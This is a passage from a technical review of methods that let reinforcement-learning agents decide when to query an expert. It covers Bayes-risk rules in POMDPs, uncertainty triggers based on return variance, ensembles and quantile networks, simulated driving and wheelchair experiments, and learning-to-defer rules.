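The limit also falls quickly as δ grows. With a discount factor of 0.95 and δ at 1%, η is 0.83, so the worst case has a weight of 17%. In the tiger problem, the worst case is receiving a reward of −100 forever, which is worth −2,000 and lowers the limit by about 336. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that most problems have no such trap, so actual performance should be much better. If a problem does have traps, a 1% chance of falling into one at each step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps.

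To keep δ small, the agent needs enough sampled models to estimate the Bayes risk accurately. If the sampling error must stay below ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of independent samples required is

n = (Rmax − Rmin)² ÷ (2(1 − γ)²ε²) × ln(1/δ)

when Rmin is below the reward for a query. The error in solving each model has to fit within the same allowance, so ε must be somewhat smaller than ξ. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that the formula called for more than 3,000 samples on their test problems, while 50 gave good results. In some cases the requirement is far higher. For the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, an allowed error of 1 and δ at 5%, it comes to about 7 million.

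The good results with 50 models are evidence that the method can work with small samples, but they do not make the theorem apply. The formula also requires independent samples, and these are not independent because forward-filtering backward-sampling produces each model from the one before.

Averaging over the models is a further limit. Suppose the tiger agent has heard two growls from the left and gives a weight of 99% to an accuracy of 0.85 and 1% to 0.60. Opening the right-hand door has an expected loss of only 0.01 × 22.8 ≈ 0.23, so the agent opens it without asking, even if the penalty for a query is just 1. If the accuracy is really 0.60, the agent loses 22.8 on average. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee is an average over the agent's prior and means little if the designer's prior is badly wrong. The average also doesn't show how widely the losses vary, which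 triggers based on return variance are designed to account for.

### Does the agent ever stop asking?

A second theorem states that the agent makes only finitely many queries, even if it runs forever. Suppose first that there are finitely many possible models and the expert is perfect. The agent asks only when every action has an expected loss greater than ξ. This includes the action the expert is about to recommend, so that action must be suboptimal under at least one model. The expert's answer rules out that model, so each query eliminates at least one model and the queries must eventually stop.

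If the rewards can take any value in a range, the number of models is infinite, but models with very similar rewards have policies of nearly the same value. The agent has no need to distinguish between models when the difference is worth less than a query. In 2008, Doshi-Velez and colleagues used this idea to count the reward models that matter, assuming that the agent had already learned the transitions and observation probabilities. With d unknown rewards, the number is at most

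[(Rmax − Rmin) ÷ ((1 − γ)ξ)]ᵈ

For the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95 and a query cost of 1, the limit is 2,200 for one unknown reward and about 10 billion for three. These limits are far too high to be useful in practice.

The proof fails if the expert can be wrong. If the agent treats every answer as certain, one mistake can eliminate the true model. Suppose the tiger agent with two growls has a true accuracy of 0.60, but the expert mistakenly tells it to open the door. The agent discards the correct model, concludes that its accuracy is 0.85, and calculates a Bayes risk of zero for opening. From then on, it opens the door whenever it hears two matching growls. The number of queries is still finite, as the theorem requires, but the agent never asks again because it is certain of the wrong model.

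*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) makes the same assumption. Its learner starts from recorded expert choices and gives zero probability to any model whose best actions do not match them.

The more tolerant weighting avoids this sudden failure, but an answer then doesn't eliminate anything, so the counting argument doesn't apply. Suppose the agent meets the two-growl situation repeatedly, learns only from the expert, and each query subtracts 1 from its reward. The expert errs independently 30% of the time, and the agent knows this rate. The agent stops asking once it has received three more answers of "listen" than of "open", or four more of "open" than of "listen". If the accuracy is 0.60, this takes about seven queries on average, with no fixed maximum. The agent reaches the wrong conclusion in about 3% of cases, or in every case if the expert makes the same mistake each time.

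The agent in the 2012 experiments also had to ask the expert whenever all its model weights fell below a threshold. Its models might all recommend the same action at that point, so the expert's answer might not rule any of them out. The proof doesn't cover these forced queries, even with a perfect expert.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also describe a way to check whether a given number of further interactions would make queries rare. The agent assumes those interactions have happened and were as uninformative as possible, then draws random beliefs and calculates how often it would still ask. To show with 95% confidence that it would ask in fewer than 10% of cases, it would have to test more than 20,000 beliefs. They offer this as a theoretical analysis and advise against using it to predict how long learning will take.

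### Experiments in simulation

The 2008 experiments compared three agents. One kept its initial models throughout. A passive learner and an active learner both updated their transition and observation probabilities from experience, but only the active learner could also query the expert. The table gives the average shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for the true model.

| Problem | States | Active learner | Passive learner | No learning |
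|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 |
| Hallway | 57 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The active learner did best on every problem. On the hallway problem, however, it was still asking at nearly every step after 50 repetitions, so the researchers gave it a list of which states could follow which. The hallway result in the table includes this help.

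The 2012 experiments used the improved inference method and six problems, ranging from the tiger problem to one with 26 states, 5 actions and 6 observations. The agents began with 50 models drawn from a flat prior, so they had no useful information about the transitions, observation probabilities or rewards. Each query carried a penalty of 1. The researchers repeated each 5,000-interaction run 10 times per problem. The expert was a program that had solved the true model more accurately than the agents solved theirs.

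The active learner's average reward stayed fairly steady from the start. It relied on the expert early on and generally made fewer queries as its models improved. By the end, it was ahead of the passive learner by 60 in the tiger problem and by 125 in the gridworld. In 2008 the gaps were about 17 and 81, but those agents started from priors that leaned slightly towards the truth, so the results are not directly comparable.

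The gaps also don't isolate the benefit of asking at the right moment. Neither learner saw a reward, and only the active learner could infer the rewards from the expert's answers. The passive learner kept drawing its rewards from the prior. In the 2008 experiments it did worse than the agent with no learning on the tiger and gridworld problems, which suggests that better knowledge of the transitions and observations can hurt performance when the rewards are wrong. A fairer test of the trigger would give a third agent the same number of queries at random times.

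The active learner's performance sometimes dipped during training, especially in problems that require an exact sequence of moves. In the shuttle problem, the passive learner nearly caught up by the end. The experiments also provide little evidence about fallible experts. The agent's calculations allowed for an error rate of 0.3, but the expert's answers came from a near-optimal policy.

### A wheelchair that asks its user

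Doshi and Roy tested the same rule with people, using the dialogue system of a robotic wheelchair. The hidden state was what the user wanted, such as a trip to the printer, and the observations were keywords from a speech recogniser. The model had 10 states, 38 observations and 21 actions, and 15 sampled models were enough to estimate the Bayes risk.

In this system the user was also the expert and knew the hidden state, so a user who wanted to go to the printer might approve the trip even though the system should have checked first. To prevent this, Doshi and Roy designed the queries to reveal the system's confidence. If the system was nearly certain, it said it thought the user definitely wanted the printer and asked whether to go there. If it was unsure, it said so, and a cautious user could tell it to confirm the destination first.

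Four users held 57 conversations with the system, which completed every request and never tried to drive to a wrong location. It made at least one policy query in 79% of the conversations in the first half of the trials and 48% in the second half. The first time a user asked for a particular place, the system made a query in 22 of 29 cases. The third time, it did so in 2 of 8.

The system also learned new words this way. When one user first asked for the "forecast", it made a policy query and learned that it should show the weather. When the same user later asked for the forecast again, it asked an ordinary question, whether they wanted the weather, instead of making another policy query.

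These results show that people could answer the queries and that the system needed fewer of them over time. But the trial was small and had no comparison group, and Doshi and Roy caution that they could not separate the system's learning from the users' getting used to it. The study also left out the driving itself, so the errors the system avoided were wrong destinations, which are less dangerous than collisions.

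### Attempts to scale up

The hardest part of the method is learning rewards from the expert's answers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that they could learn transition and observation probabilities in problems with more than 26 states, but learning rewards from queries alone was becoming intractable.

One response was to learn only part of the model. In *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters* (2010), Atrash and Pineau assumed that the rewards and transitions were known and learned only the observation probabilities of a voice-controlled wheelchair. Their agent kept 20 models and adjusted its estimates towards those that chose the same action as the expert. The expert, a hand-built program, answered at every step, so the experiment did not test when to ask.

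Other work has extended Bayesian learning to larger problems without using an expert. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) used simulated look-ahead to handle significantly larger problems with unknown rules than earlier methods could. Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023), in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, applied a similar approach to physical robots working with people. A simulator supplied the rules for the robot's own movements, so neural networks learned only how the person behaved. In two tasks, the robot performed almost as well as possible after a handful of real episodes, but it was given the rewards in advance.

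*Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) also uses candidate models but gives each one its own expert, a program that can act well if that model is true. The agent combines the experts' recommendations, then trains a second policy to improve on the result. This policy can learn to take actions that reduce model uncertainty, whereas an agent following the Bayes-risk rule reduces it only by asking. Because the method needs an expert for every model, it suits simulated experts better than a person.

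Work on learning rewards from experts has also continued, mostly for problems with a visible state. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, an agent learns how bad mud, water and lava are by choosing where the expert should start the next demonstration. The agent that Vuorio and colleagues trained with a deep network faces hidden information but doesn't decide when to consult the expert. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still described classical Bayesian reinforcement learning solutions as impractical for complex tasks. None of these later systems combines hidden states, rewards learned from an expert's answers and a Bayes-risk rule for when to ask.

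## Measuring uncertainty in agents built on neural networks

The Bayes-risk rule needs a set of candidate models that the agent can solve and compare. An agent that drives a car from camera images usually has no such set. Its neural network maps each observation directly to Q-values or action probabilities, without representing the environment's rules as separate parameters. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of uncertainty that can be computed from the network itself. The agent asks the expert when the chosen measure exceeds a threshold.

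These measures require much less computation than the Bayes risk. However, none of them estimates how much reward the agent would lose by acting alone, so each can be low when the agent badly needs help, or high when it doesn't.

### The variance of the return

*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He et al., 2023) proposes HULA, an agent that asks for help when its return is hard to predict. During training, HULA learns the variance of the return as well as the average, and it doesn't need an expert until deployment.

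The variance of a return R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. The Q-value already gives the average of R, so the agent only has to learn the average of R², called the second moment and written M. The return is the immediate reward r plus the discounted return from the next step, R′. Squaring this sum gives

R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′²

Averaging both sides turns R′ into the next step's Q-value and R′² into its second moment:

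M(s, a) = r² + 2γr Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)

variance = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

Here a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′, and the right-hand side of the first equation is averaged over possible next states. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of M a little towards the value this equation gives, as it does for Q.

Suppose the tiger agent has heard two growls from the left and opens the right-hand door. It earns 10 with probability 0.97 and −100 with probability 0.03, so Q is 6.7, M is 399 and the variance is about 354. If a step with a fixed reward of −1 comes first, the recursion correctly gives the same variance, because a fixed penalty adds no spread. The equation printed in the paper omits the factor r in the middle term and would give 381.

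At deployment, HULA asks the expert when the variance is at or above a threshold. The paper's algorithm and text use this rule throughout, except for one sentence in the introduction, where the agent asks when the variance falls below the threshold.

Computing the variance as M − Q² can be unstable because M and Q are learned separately. If the true Q is 90 and M is 8,200, the variance is 100, but an estimate of 91 for Q gives −81. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) avoids the subtraction by learning the variance itself recursively. In the simplest case, the variance at one step is the average squared prediction error at that step plus γ² times the variance at the next. Errors in the value function then cause only proportional errors in the variance.

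### HULA with a 5×5 view

Singi and colleagues tested HULA in a grid world where the agent must reach a goal but sees only the 5×5 block of cells around itself. Some parts of the map look identical in this view, so the same action can lead to the goal from one place and into a wall from another. The expert sees the whole map and always gives the best action.

To check the variance estimates, the researchers ran the agent's policy many times without an expert and measured how much its returns varied from each state. HULA had identified 80% of the five states with the highest variance and 70% of the top ten. They also trained a second kind of agent that could call the expert during training but was penalized for each call. HULA earned higher returns than this agent when the budget was more than two calls but no more than eight. With more calls, the two did about equally well.

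The variance captures state uncertainty here because the agent treats its current view as the state. When two places look the same but lead to different returns, the difference adds to the variance the agent learns for that view. The estimate isn't exact, though, because the recursion assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant to the future. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in either of two corridors that look identical throughout. One gives rewards of +1 and then +5, and the other gives −1 and then −5. The returns are +6 and −6, so the variance is 36 without discounting. The recursion gives 26 because it omits the correlation between the first and second rewards.

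Singi and colleagues also ran tests in which the agent knew its exact location but often slipped in a random direction. The expert never slipped, so it offered better control as well as better knowledge. On one map with a shortcut between traps, HULA identified only one of the five highest-variance states and earned less reward than the penalty-trained agent, which had learned to head for the shortcut because it could call the expert there. HULA had learned to act alone, so it went around the dangerous area and missed the reward it could have reached with the expert's help.

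### An agent that is certain to fail

A robot that cannot open a locked door might receive the same penalties every time it tries. The variance of its return would then be zero, so HULA would never ask for help, even if an expert could open the door at once. Singi and colleagues reason that an expert has fewer ways to help when the variance is low. That is reasonable if the agent is certain to succeed, but not if it is certain to fail.

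The problem also affects agents that are likely, but not certain, to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the return of an agent that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). This variance peaks at a 50% chance of success and is 0.0475 at both 5% and 95%. The agent's Q-values would distinguish these last two cases, at 0.05 and 0.95, but the rule doesn't use them.

A second weakness is that return variance describes the training environment. If the floor becomes slippery after deployment, the network still produces the old variance for each view. Return variance therefore measures state uncertainty and outcome randomness, but almost no model uncertainty.

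### Disagreement between value estimates

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) introduced Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), a method that targets model uncertainty to make better use of limited advice during training. Later triggers based on disagreement, including the one in the driving system described below, build on the same idea.

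The network has several output layers, called heads, each giving its own Q-value for every action. The heads start with different random weights and learn from different random selections of the agent's experience. At first their predictions differ widely. As the agent gathers data about a situation, the heads all move towards the correct values and so towards one another. The measure is the variance between the h heads, averaged over the actions:

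μ(s) = (1 ÷ |A|) Σₐ variance of [Q₁(s, a), …, Qₕ(s, a)]

The agent takes the expert's action when μ is above a fixed threshold and the expert is available. Otherwise it explores as usual. It learns from the resulting rewards in both cases, so it can eventually do better than the expert.

Da Silva and colleagues used five heads. In a small grid world with holes, the threshold was 0.11 and the agent had a budget of 700 steps of advice. RCMP did better than an agent with no advice and one advised at random times. It tied with "importance advising", in which the expert gives advice when its own Q-values for the best and worst actions are far apart. RCMP stopped asking once the heads agreed, so it used less advice than the other two advised agents, which used their whole budgets. In the video game Pong, with a threshold of 0.1, RCMP did better than all the alternatives and again used less advice.

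The agent that received advice at random times provides a comparison that the Bayes-risk experiments lacked. However, both tasks were simulated games. The grid world's state was visible, and in Pong the network had a memory that could make up for information missing from a single screenshot.

RCMP can ask the expert even when the best action is clear, because it averages the variance over all actions, including ones the agent would never take. Suppose the tiger agent has heard several growls from the left. All its heads give the highest value to opening the right-hand door, but half estimate the value of opening the left-hand door at −80 and half at −110. The variance for that action is 225, and if the heads give the same values for the other two actions, the average over all three is 75. An agent using the Bayes risk would not ask, since the same action is best under every model.

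Heads can also agree when they should be uncertain. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training on resampled data provides no uncertainty beyond what comes from the data. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample contains only zeros, so all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues propose adding a second network with fixed random weights to each member of the ensemble. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel out the random one. Elsewhere the random networks still affect the predictions, so the members disagree.

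### Choosing a fixed threshold

An RCMP threshold has no natural unit, so a designer can't compare it with the cost of a query. In *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Nuttall (2022) tested RCMP on four standard control tasks with a visible state and used thresholds ranging from 0.05 on one task to 16 on another.

Nuttall also tested two alternatives to the ensemble. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the output changes, while a variance network learns to predict the spread of its own training targets. On a pole-balancing task, all three methods used a threshold of 0.3 and a limit of 2,000 queries. With dropout, the agent used all its queries within 25 episodes, while with the ensemble it made none until after episode 30. The dropout measure kept rising even after the agent had solved the task.

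The variance network earned significantly more reward than the ensemble on two of the four tasks, and the differences on the other two were not significant. The variance network measures randomness in outcomes, while the ensemble measures model uncertainty, so model uncertainty is not always the better trigger for asking the expert, even when the agent asks in order to learn.

Nuttall then checked whether the uncertainty estimates were calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. None of the three methods gave well-calibrated intervals for Q-values, and most of the intervals were too narrow. A designer therefore can't read the estimates as probabilities of error.

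### Uncertainty about which action to take

Some agents learn action probabilities instead of Q-values. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, apply dropout to such an agent and consult a language model when it is uncertain. They run the network 100 times on the same observation, with different parts switched off each time, and obtain 100 sets of action probabilities. The trigger uses the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all actions are equally likely:

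total uncertainty = entropy of the average probabilities

aleatoric part = average of the separate entropies

epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

Suppose there are two actions, left and right. If every run gives each action a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is zero. If half the runs give left a probability of 1 and the other half give right a probability of 1, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is 0.69. The total is 0.69 in both cases, and Monteiro and colleagues use the total to decide when to ask the expert.

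An agent's entropy can be high even when little is at stake. If two routes to its goal are equally short, the agent may be completely undecided between them but lose nothing by picking either. Its entropy can also be low when it is often wrong. Suppose two places look identical, and left is the right choice in 60% of visits. If the agent has no memory and mistakes are equally bad in both places, it earns the most reward by always going left. After enough training, its entropy may be close to zero, although it is wrong in 40% of visits.

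In *When to ASK*, the agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The language model did not improve performance on maps of the size used in training, but it helped on transfer tasks, where the reward reached 0.95. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) then tested the trigger on three tasks with hidden state, using an agent that reacted only to its latest observation. In a maze of four rooms, the success rate rose from 53% without help to 70% with it. The language model needed a record of the places the agent had visited and a chance to reason briefly. When it received only the agent's current view, it almost never suggested a different action.

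The third task was a card game in which the player predicts whether the next card will be higher or lower. The best strategy depends on all the cards seen so far, but the agent could see only one. It asked the expert at 60% to 69% of steps, and accuracy rose only from 72% to 74%. If the agent could remember the earlier cards, it would be much less uncertain and might not need to ask so often. Monteiro and colleagues leave adding memory to the agent for future work.

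### Quantile networks and the worst outcomes

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed combination of these measures. Its driving system estimates both model uncertainty and the spread of outcomes, and asks for expert advice when either is unusually high.

The system uses an implicit quantile network, which predicts the whole distribution of the return instead of only its average. Given an observation o, an action a and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, the network predicts Z_τ(o, a), the value that the return will fall below with probability τ. For example, τ = 0.1 gives the value that separates the worst 10% of returns from the rest. Several heads share the part of the network that processes the observation, and each learns from a different subset of the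 stored experience.

These quantiles also give the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the tiger problem, opening the right-hand door after two growls from the left has an average payoff of +6.7. The tiger is behind that door in 3% of cases, which make up about 30% of the worst tenth of outcomes. The CVaR for α = 0.1 is therefore about 0.30 × (−100) + 0.70 × 10 ≈ −23.

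Abouelazm and colleagues tested two measures of disagreement between the heads:

- The Wasserstein measure takes two heads, finds the absolute difference between their predictions at each quantile, and averages these differences. It then averages over all pairs of heads and all actions.
- The CVaR measure calculates each head's CVaR for an action, takes the variance between the heads, and averages over the actions.

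If two heads agree about how bad a crash would be but disagree about the reward for a quick crossing, the Wasserstein measure rises and the CVaR measure does not, so the CVaR measure mainly captures disagreement about danger. Like RCMP, both measures include actions the agent would not choose.

The system measures the spread of outcomes only for the action it is about to take, the one with the highest CVaR averaged over the heads. It averages the heads' predictions at each quantile in the worst fraction α, then takes the variance of those averages. The agent acts on its current camera image, a map from its laser scanner, and its own speed and acceleration. Traffic hidden from view at a junction adds to the predicted spread, as does sensor noise, and Abouelazm and colleagues count both as aleatoric uncertainty.

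The lower-tail variance can rank two risks in the wrong order. After two growls from the left, the worst tenth of outcomes from opening the right-hand door includes both tigers and rewards, and its variance is about 2,550. After only one growl, the tiger is behind that door in 15% of cases, so every outcome in the worst tenth is −100 and the variance is zero. The variance is therefore lower after one growl, even though opening the door is much more dangerous. CVaR ranks the risks correctly, at −100 after one growl and −23 after two, so an agent that asked whenever CVaR fell too low would not have this problem.

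### Thresholds based on recent experience

Abouelazm and colleagues avoid fixed thresholds by comparing each measure with its own recent values. The agent keeps a moving window of past values for each one and asks when

disagreement > its β-th percentile, or lower-tail variance > its β-th percentile

They do not state which percentile they used in training.

Suppose each measure's threshold is its 90th percentile and the distribution of values is stable. Each measure then exceeds its threshold on about 10% of steps, however safe the road is. The agent meets the condition for asking on about 10% of steps if the two measures always exceed their thresholds at the same time, 19% if they are independent, and 20% if they never exceed them at the same time. The agent therefore asks about the most unusual moments on an empty road even though they are harmless, and it treats about 90% of each measure's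 values as normal even in traffic where every moment is dangerous.

The rate of asking changes only while the distribution of uncertainty values is changing. If the window holds 1,000 steps and a sudden hazard pushes every new value above all the old ones, the agent asks at every step for about the first 100. After that, the high values begin to raise the threshold. When the window contains 200 of them, the agent asks at about half of the new steps, and once it contains only high values, the rate is back to 10%, even if the hazard is as great as before. An agent whose uncertainty is falling steadily asks less than 10% of the time, because its latest values are lower than most in the window.

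A percentile threshold on uncertainty limits how often the agent asks for advice. The designer does not have to guess the scale of the uncertainty estimates, and the agent asks only when its uncertainty is unusually high. But the threshold does not limit how much risk the agent may take without asking.

Nuttall had earlier proposed a similar rule that also depends on the agent's progress. The agent asks when its uncertainty is higher than a given proportion of recent values, initially 75%. The proportion rises by 5 percentage points when the latest return is at least as high as the recent average and falls by 5 points otherwise. On the pole-balancing task, this rule cut the dropout agent's queries by a third. Across the tasks, results were similar to those with tuned fixed thresholds. However, an agent that improves at ordinary driving would ask less under this rule, even if it had learned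 nothing about rare dangers.

### Commitment and cooldown

In the driving system, each trigger gives the expert control for several steps, called a commitment period, so that the agent can experience a whole manoeuvre. The agent then cannot ask again during a cooldown period. If both periods last five steps and the chance of a trigger is 19% at each step outside them, the expert would drive about 35% of the time. A threshold that seems selective can therefore lead to a lot of supervision.

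Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a way to end a takeover early. The system uses the heads' CVaR estimates to calculate the probability that the agent's own action is better than the expert's. It returns control to the agent when this probability exceeds λρᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the takeover began, λ is the initial threshold, and ρ is between 0 and 1, so the threshold falls as the takeover continues.

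The agent stores the expert's actions alongside its own and learns from both using the same reward function. It gives the expert's actions no bonus, so it can learn to reject bad advice. A separate budget limits advice to a fraction of the training steps.

### Results in simulated driving

In the experiments, the agent had to cross junctions without traffic lights or signs in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent controlled acceleration and braking, while another program steered. The expert, available only during training, was CARLA's own rule-based traffic controller, which knows the position of every vehicle. The researchers trained each version three times and tested every trained agent three times on junctions it had not seen. A traffic density of 1.0 means the maximum number of vehicles.

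All versions in this table that have an expert use the CVaR measure of disagreement. The numbers in brackets are the lengths of the commitment and cooldown periods.

| Version | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, no expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| (5, 5), 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| (1, 1), 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| (20, 10), 50% budget | 71.2% | 60.0% |
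| (10, 20), 50% budget | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| (5, 5), 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| (5, 5), 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| (5, 5), 75% budget, early stopping | 72.1% | 59.3% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report a 5–7% gain in success, or 6.5 and 5.4 percentage points for the best version. That version still collided, left the road or ran out of time in 26% of trials at the lower density and 39% at the higher one. The gains are about as large as the variation between runs. At the lower density, the standard deviation was 4.8 points for the best version and 5.4 for the network without an expert.

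Several versions did worse than having no expert. With a 75% budget, failures at full density rose from 44% to 53%. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on the expert, and early stopping recovered most of the loss. At a 50% budget, early stopping made results slightly worse. Single-step advice barely helped at the lower density and made results worse at the higher one, so the length of a takeover mattered at least as much as the decision to start it.

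Results with the Wasserstein measure were generally a little lower. The version with (5, 5) periods succeeded in 72.6% and 57.8% of trials at the two densities, and the version with (10, 10) periods succeeded in 67.9% and 60.6%. Raising the budget to 75% reduced the latter rates to 62.2% and 44.0%.

These experiments do not show that the uncertainty measures identified good moments to ask. Unlike Da Silva and colleagues, Abouelazm and colleagues did not include an agent that received the same amount of advice at random or regular times, so some or all of the improvement could have come from practising with an expert for part of the training.

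A final test used the lower-tail variance after training, when no expert was available. The car braked to a stop whenever the variance exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of validation drives. With the CVaR measure, success rose to 76.1% at the lower density and 67.2% at the higher one. Running out of time counted as a failure, so the car could not succeed by waiting indefinitely to avoid collisions. Because this threshold stays fixed during a drive, it can trigger more often when the road is more dangerous, unlike the moving threshold. The braking rule did not help every version. At the lower density, the Wasserstein agent with the rule succeeded in 71.4% of trials, slightly below the best agent without the rule.

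### Places that look alike and places never visited

An agent that observes only part of its environment's state can be uncertain because two familiar places look the same. Learning which place it is in may then be enough to resolve the uncertainty. The agent can also be uncertain because it has never been in its current situation, in which case it may not know what to do even if it learns its exact location.

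Return variance and ensemble disagreement can sometimes distinguish these cases. Suppose an agent visits two identical-looking corridors equally often, and turning right earns 10 in one and nothing in the other. With enough experience, every head predicts the average, 5, so disagreement approaches zero, but the return variance stays at 25. In a place that looks unlike anything in training, the heads are likely to disagree, and the variance estimate is unreliable. Triggers that use both measures, like the one in the driving system, can therefore respond to both kinds of uncertainty.

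The combination fails when a new place looks exactly like a familiar one. An agent without memory receives the same input in both places, so any uncertainty measure calculated from that input gives the same result. *ASK in the Dark*, by Monteiro and colleagues, gives the example of a door that has moved since training. The agent's view still looks familiar, so the agent confidently takes the wrong route.

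*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several methods of estimating uncertainty, testing them in environments that differ from those used in training. Two of them, deep kernel learning and posterior networks, reliably gave higher epistemic uncertainty for most kinds of change, but even they can't detect a change that doesn't affect the network's input.

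An agent that remembers which way it came can tell the two corridors apart, and the return variance in each then falls to zero.

However, giving the network past observations is not always enough. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained a simulated car to follow a fully informed teacher more closely when an ensemble of five networks disagreed. Each network predicted the next observation from the last three, with hidden vehicles recorded as zeros in both the input and the correct answer. With half the vehicles hidden at any time, disagreement soon became low, and the teacher's influence fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. The networks had learned to predict what the car would see, which gave little information about the traffic it couldn't see.

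Haklidir calls this "observability blindness". Over three runs, the average return was 89.2, compared with 116.5 for a version that reduced the teacher's influence on a fixed schedule and measured no uncertainty. Haklidir suggests training the ensemble to predict the full state, which a simulator can provide, but did not test this. With enough data, those networks might also converge on the average position of a hidden car. A network that predicts the range of possible positions would measure the state uncertainty more directly.

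Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a related failure in a simulated robot that pushes a block. Three networks each predicted the next camera image, in compressed form, from the last three images. Under normal conditions, their disagreement predicted the size of their one-step-ahead errors fairly well. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.8, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. A detector set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

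The three images contained evidence that the floor was slippery, because the block kept sliding after the push. Khan and Šiljak altered the networks' inputs and found that the networks used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. A larger ensemble would probably have the same problem. The difference between the predicted and actual images, however, roughly doubled on the slippery floor. The robot can calculate that difference only after it has moved, so a trigger based on it could call an expert after the first slip but could not prevent that slip.

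## High uncertainty or expected benefit: when asking pays

With an uncertainty trigger, the agent asks the expert when it cannot predict what will happen or doesn't know what to do. The main objection to such triggers is that they depend only on the agent, not on what the expert could do about the problem. The objection rests on the claims that asking has drawbacks, that the expert may do no better than the agent, and that help can come too late. If these claims hold, the agent should ask when the benefit of the expert's help outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which is not always when the agent is most uncertain.

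The penalty for asking an expert can change with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system in which a language model can pass questions to human reviewers. In each round, the system incurs a penalty for every question in the queue, for passing on a new question, and for any wrong answer the language model gives. Suppose a waiting question adds 0.5 per round to the total penalty and the reviewers clear one question every two rounds. A question that joins an empty queue adds 1 in waiting penalties, while a question that joins behind nine others adds 10. The language model's uncertainty may be the same for both, but the second question has to benefit much more from a review to be worth passing on.

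Asking may not help when the case is hard for the expert too. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines systems in which one model passes the cases it is least confident about to a second model. When the labels in the data are very noisy, the first model has low confidence, but the second may be no more accurate. When the second model is a specialist, the first may pass it cases outside its specialty, on which the specialist does worse than the first model would have.

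The timing of help matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. Two agents that are equally likely to fail may therefore differ greatly in how much they need help. The paper uses the intervention advantage, which is the expected utility of intervening now minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue, given everything that has happened so far.

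### The learning-to-defer rule

Researchers have worked out the comparison between agent and expert most fully for single predictions, in a field called learning to defer. Earlier work let a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) extended this by accounting for how well the next decision-maker would handle the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) then described a system with two learned functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether the classifier or the expert should predict.

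When the classifier is already fixed, the best rule is simple. As Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state it in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, the classifier should defer when

its own expected loss − the expert's expected loss ≥ the query cost

For example, suppose a program recommends treatments, a wrong recommendation loses 100, and consulting a doctor costs 5.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
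|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program is right | 55% | 85% |
| Chance that the doctor is right | 57% | 97% |
| Program's expected loss | 45 | 15 |
| Doctor's expected loss | 43 | 3 |
| Benefit of asking, before the query cost | 2 | 12 |
| Better choice | Decide alone | Defer |

The program is much less certain about patient A, but the doctor can hardly improve on its recommendation. If the program follows the rule, the total cost for the two patients is 45 + 3 + 5 = 53. If it can make only one query and uses it on the more uncertain case, the total is 43 + 5 + 15 = 63, which is worse than the 60 for never asking. Lowering the uncertainty threshold until the program asks about both patients gives a total of 56. This is still higher than 53 because the query about patient A adds 5 and reduces the other costs by only 2.

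Under this rule, the agent's uncertainty is enough to decide when to ask if the expert is equally likely to err in every case. Only the agent's expected loss then varies, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that deferring the least confident cases is optimal. The original Bayes-risk rule of Doshi-Velez and colleagues is an example of this case, with the expert's expected loss always zero.

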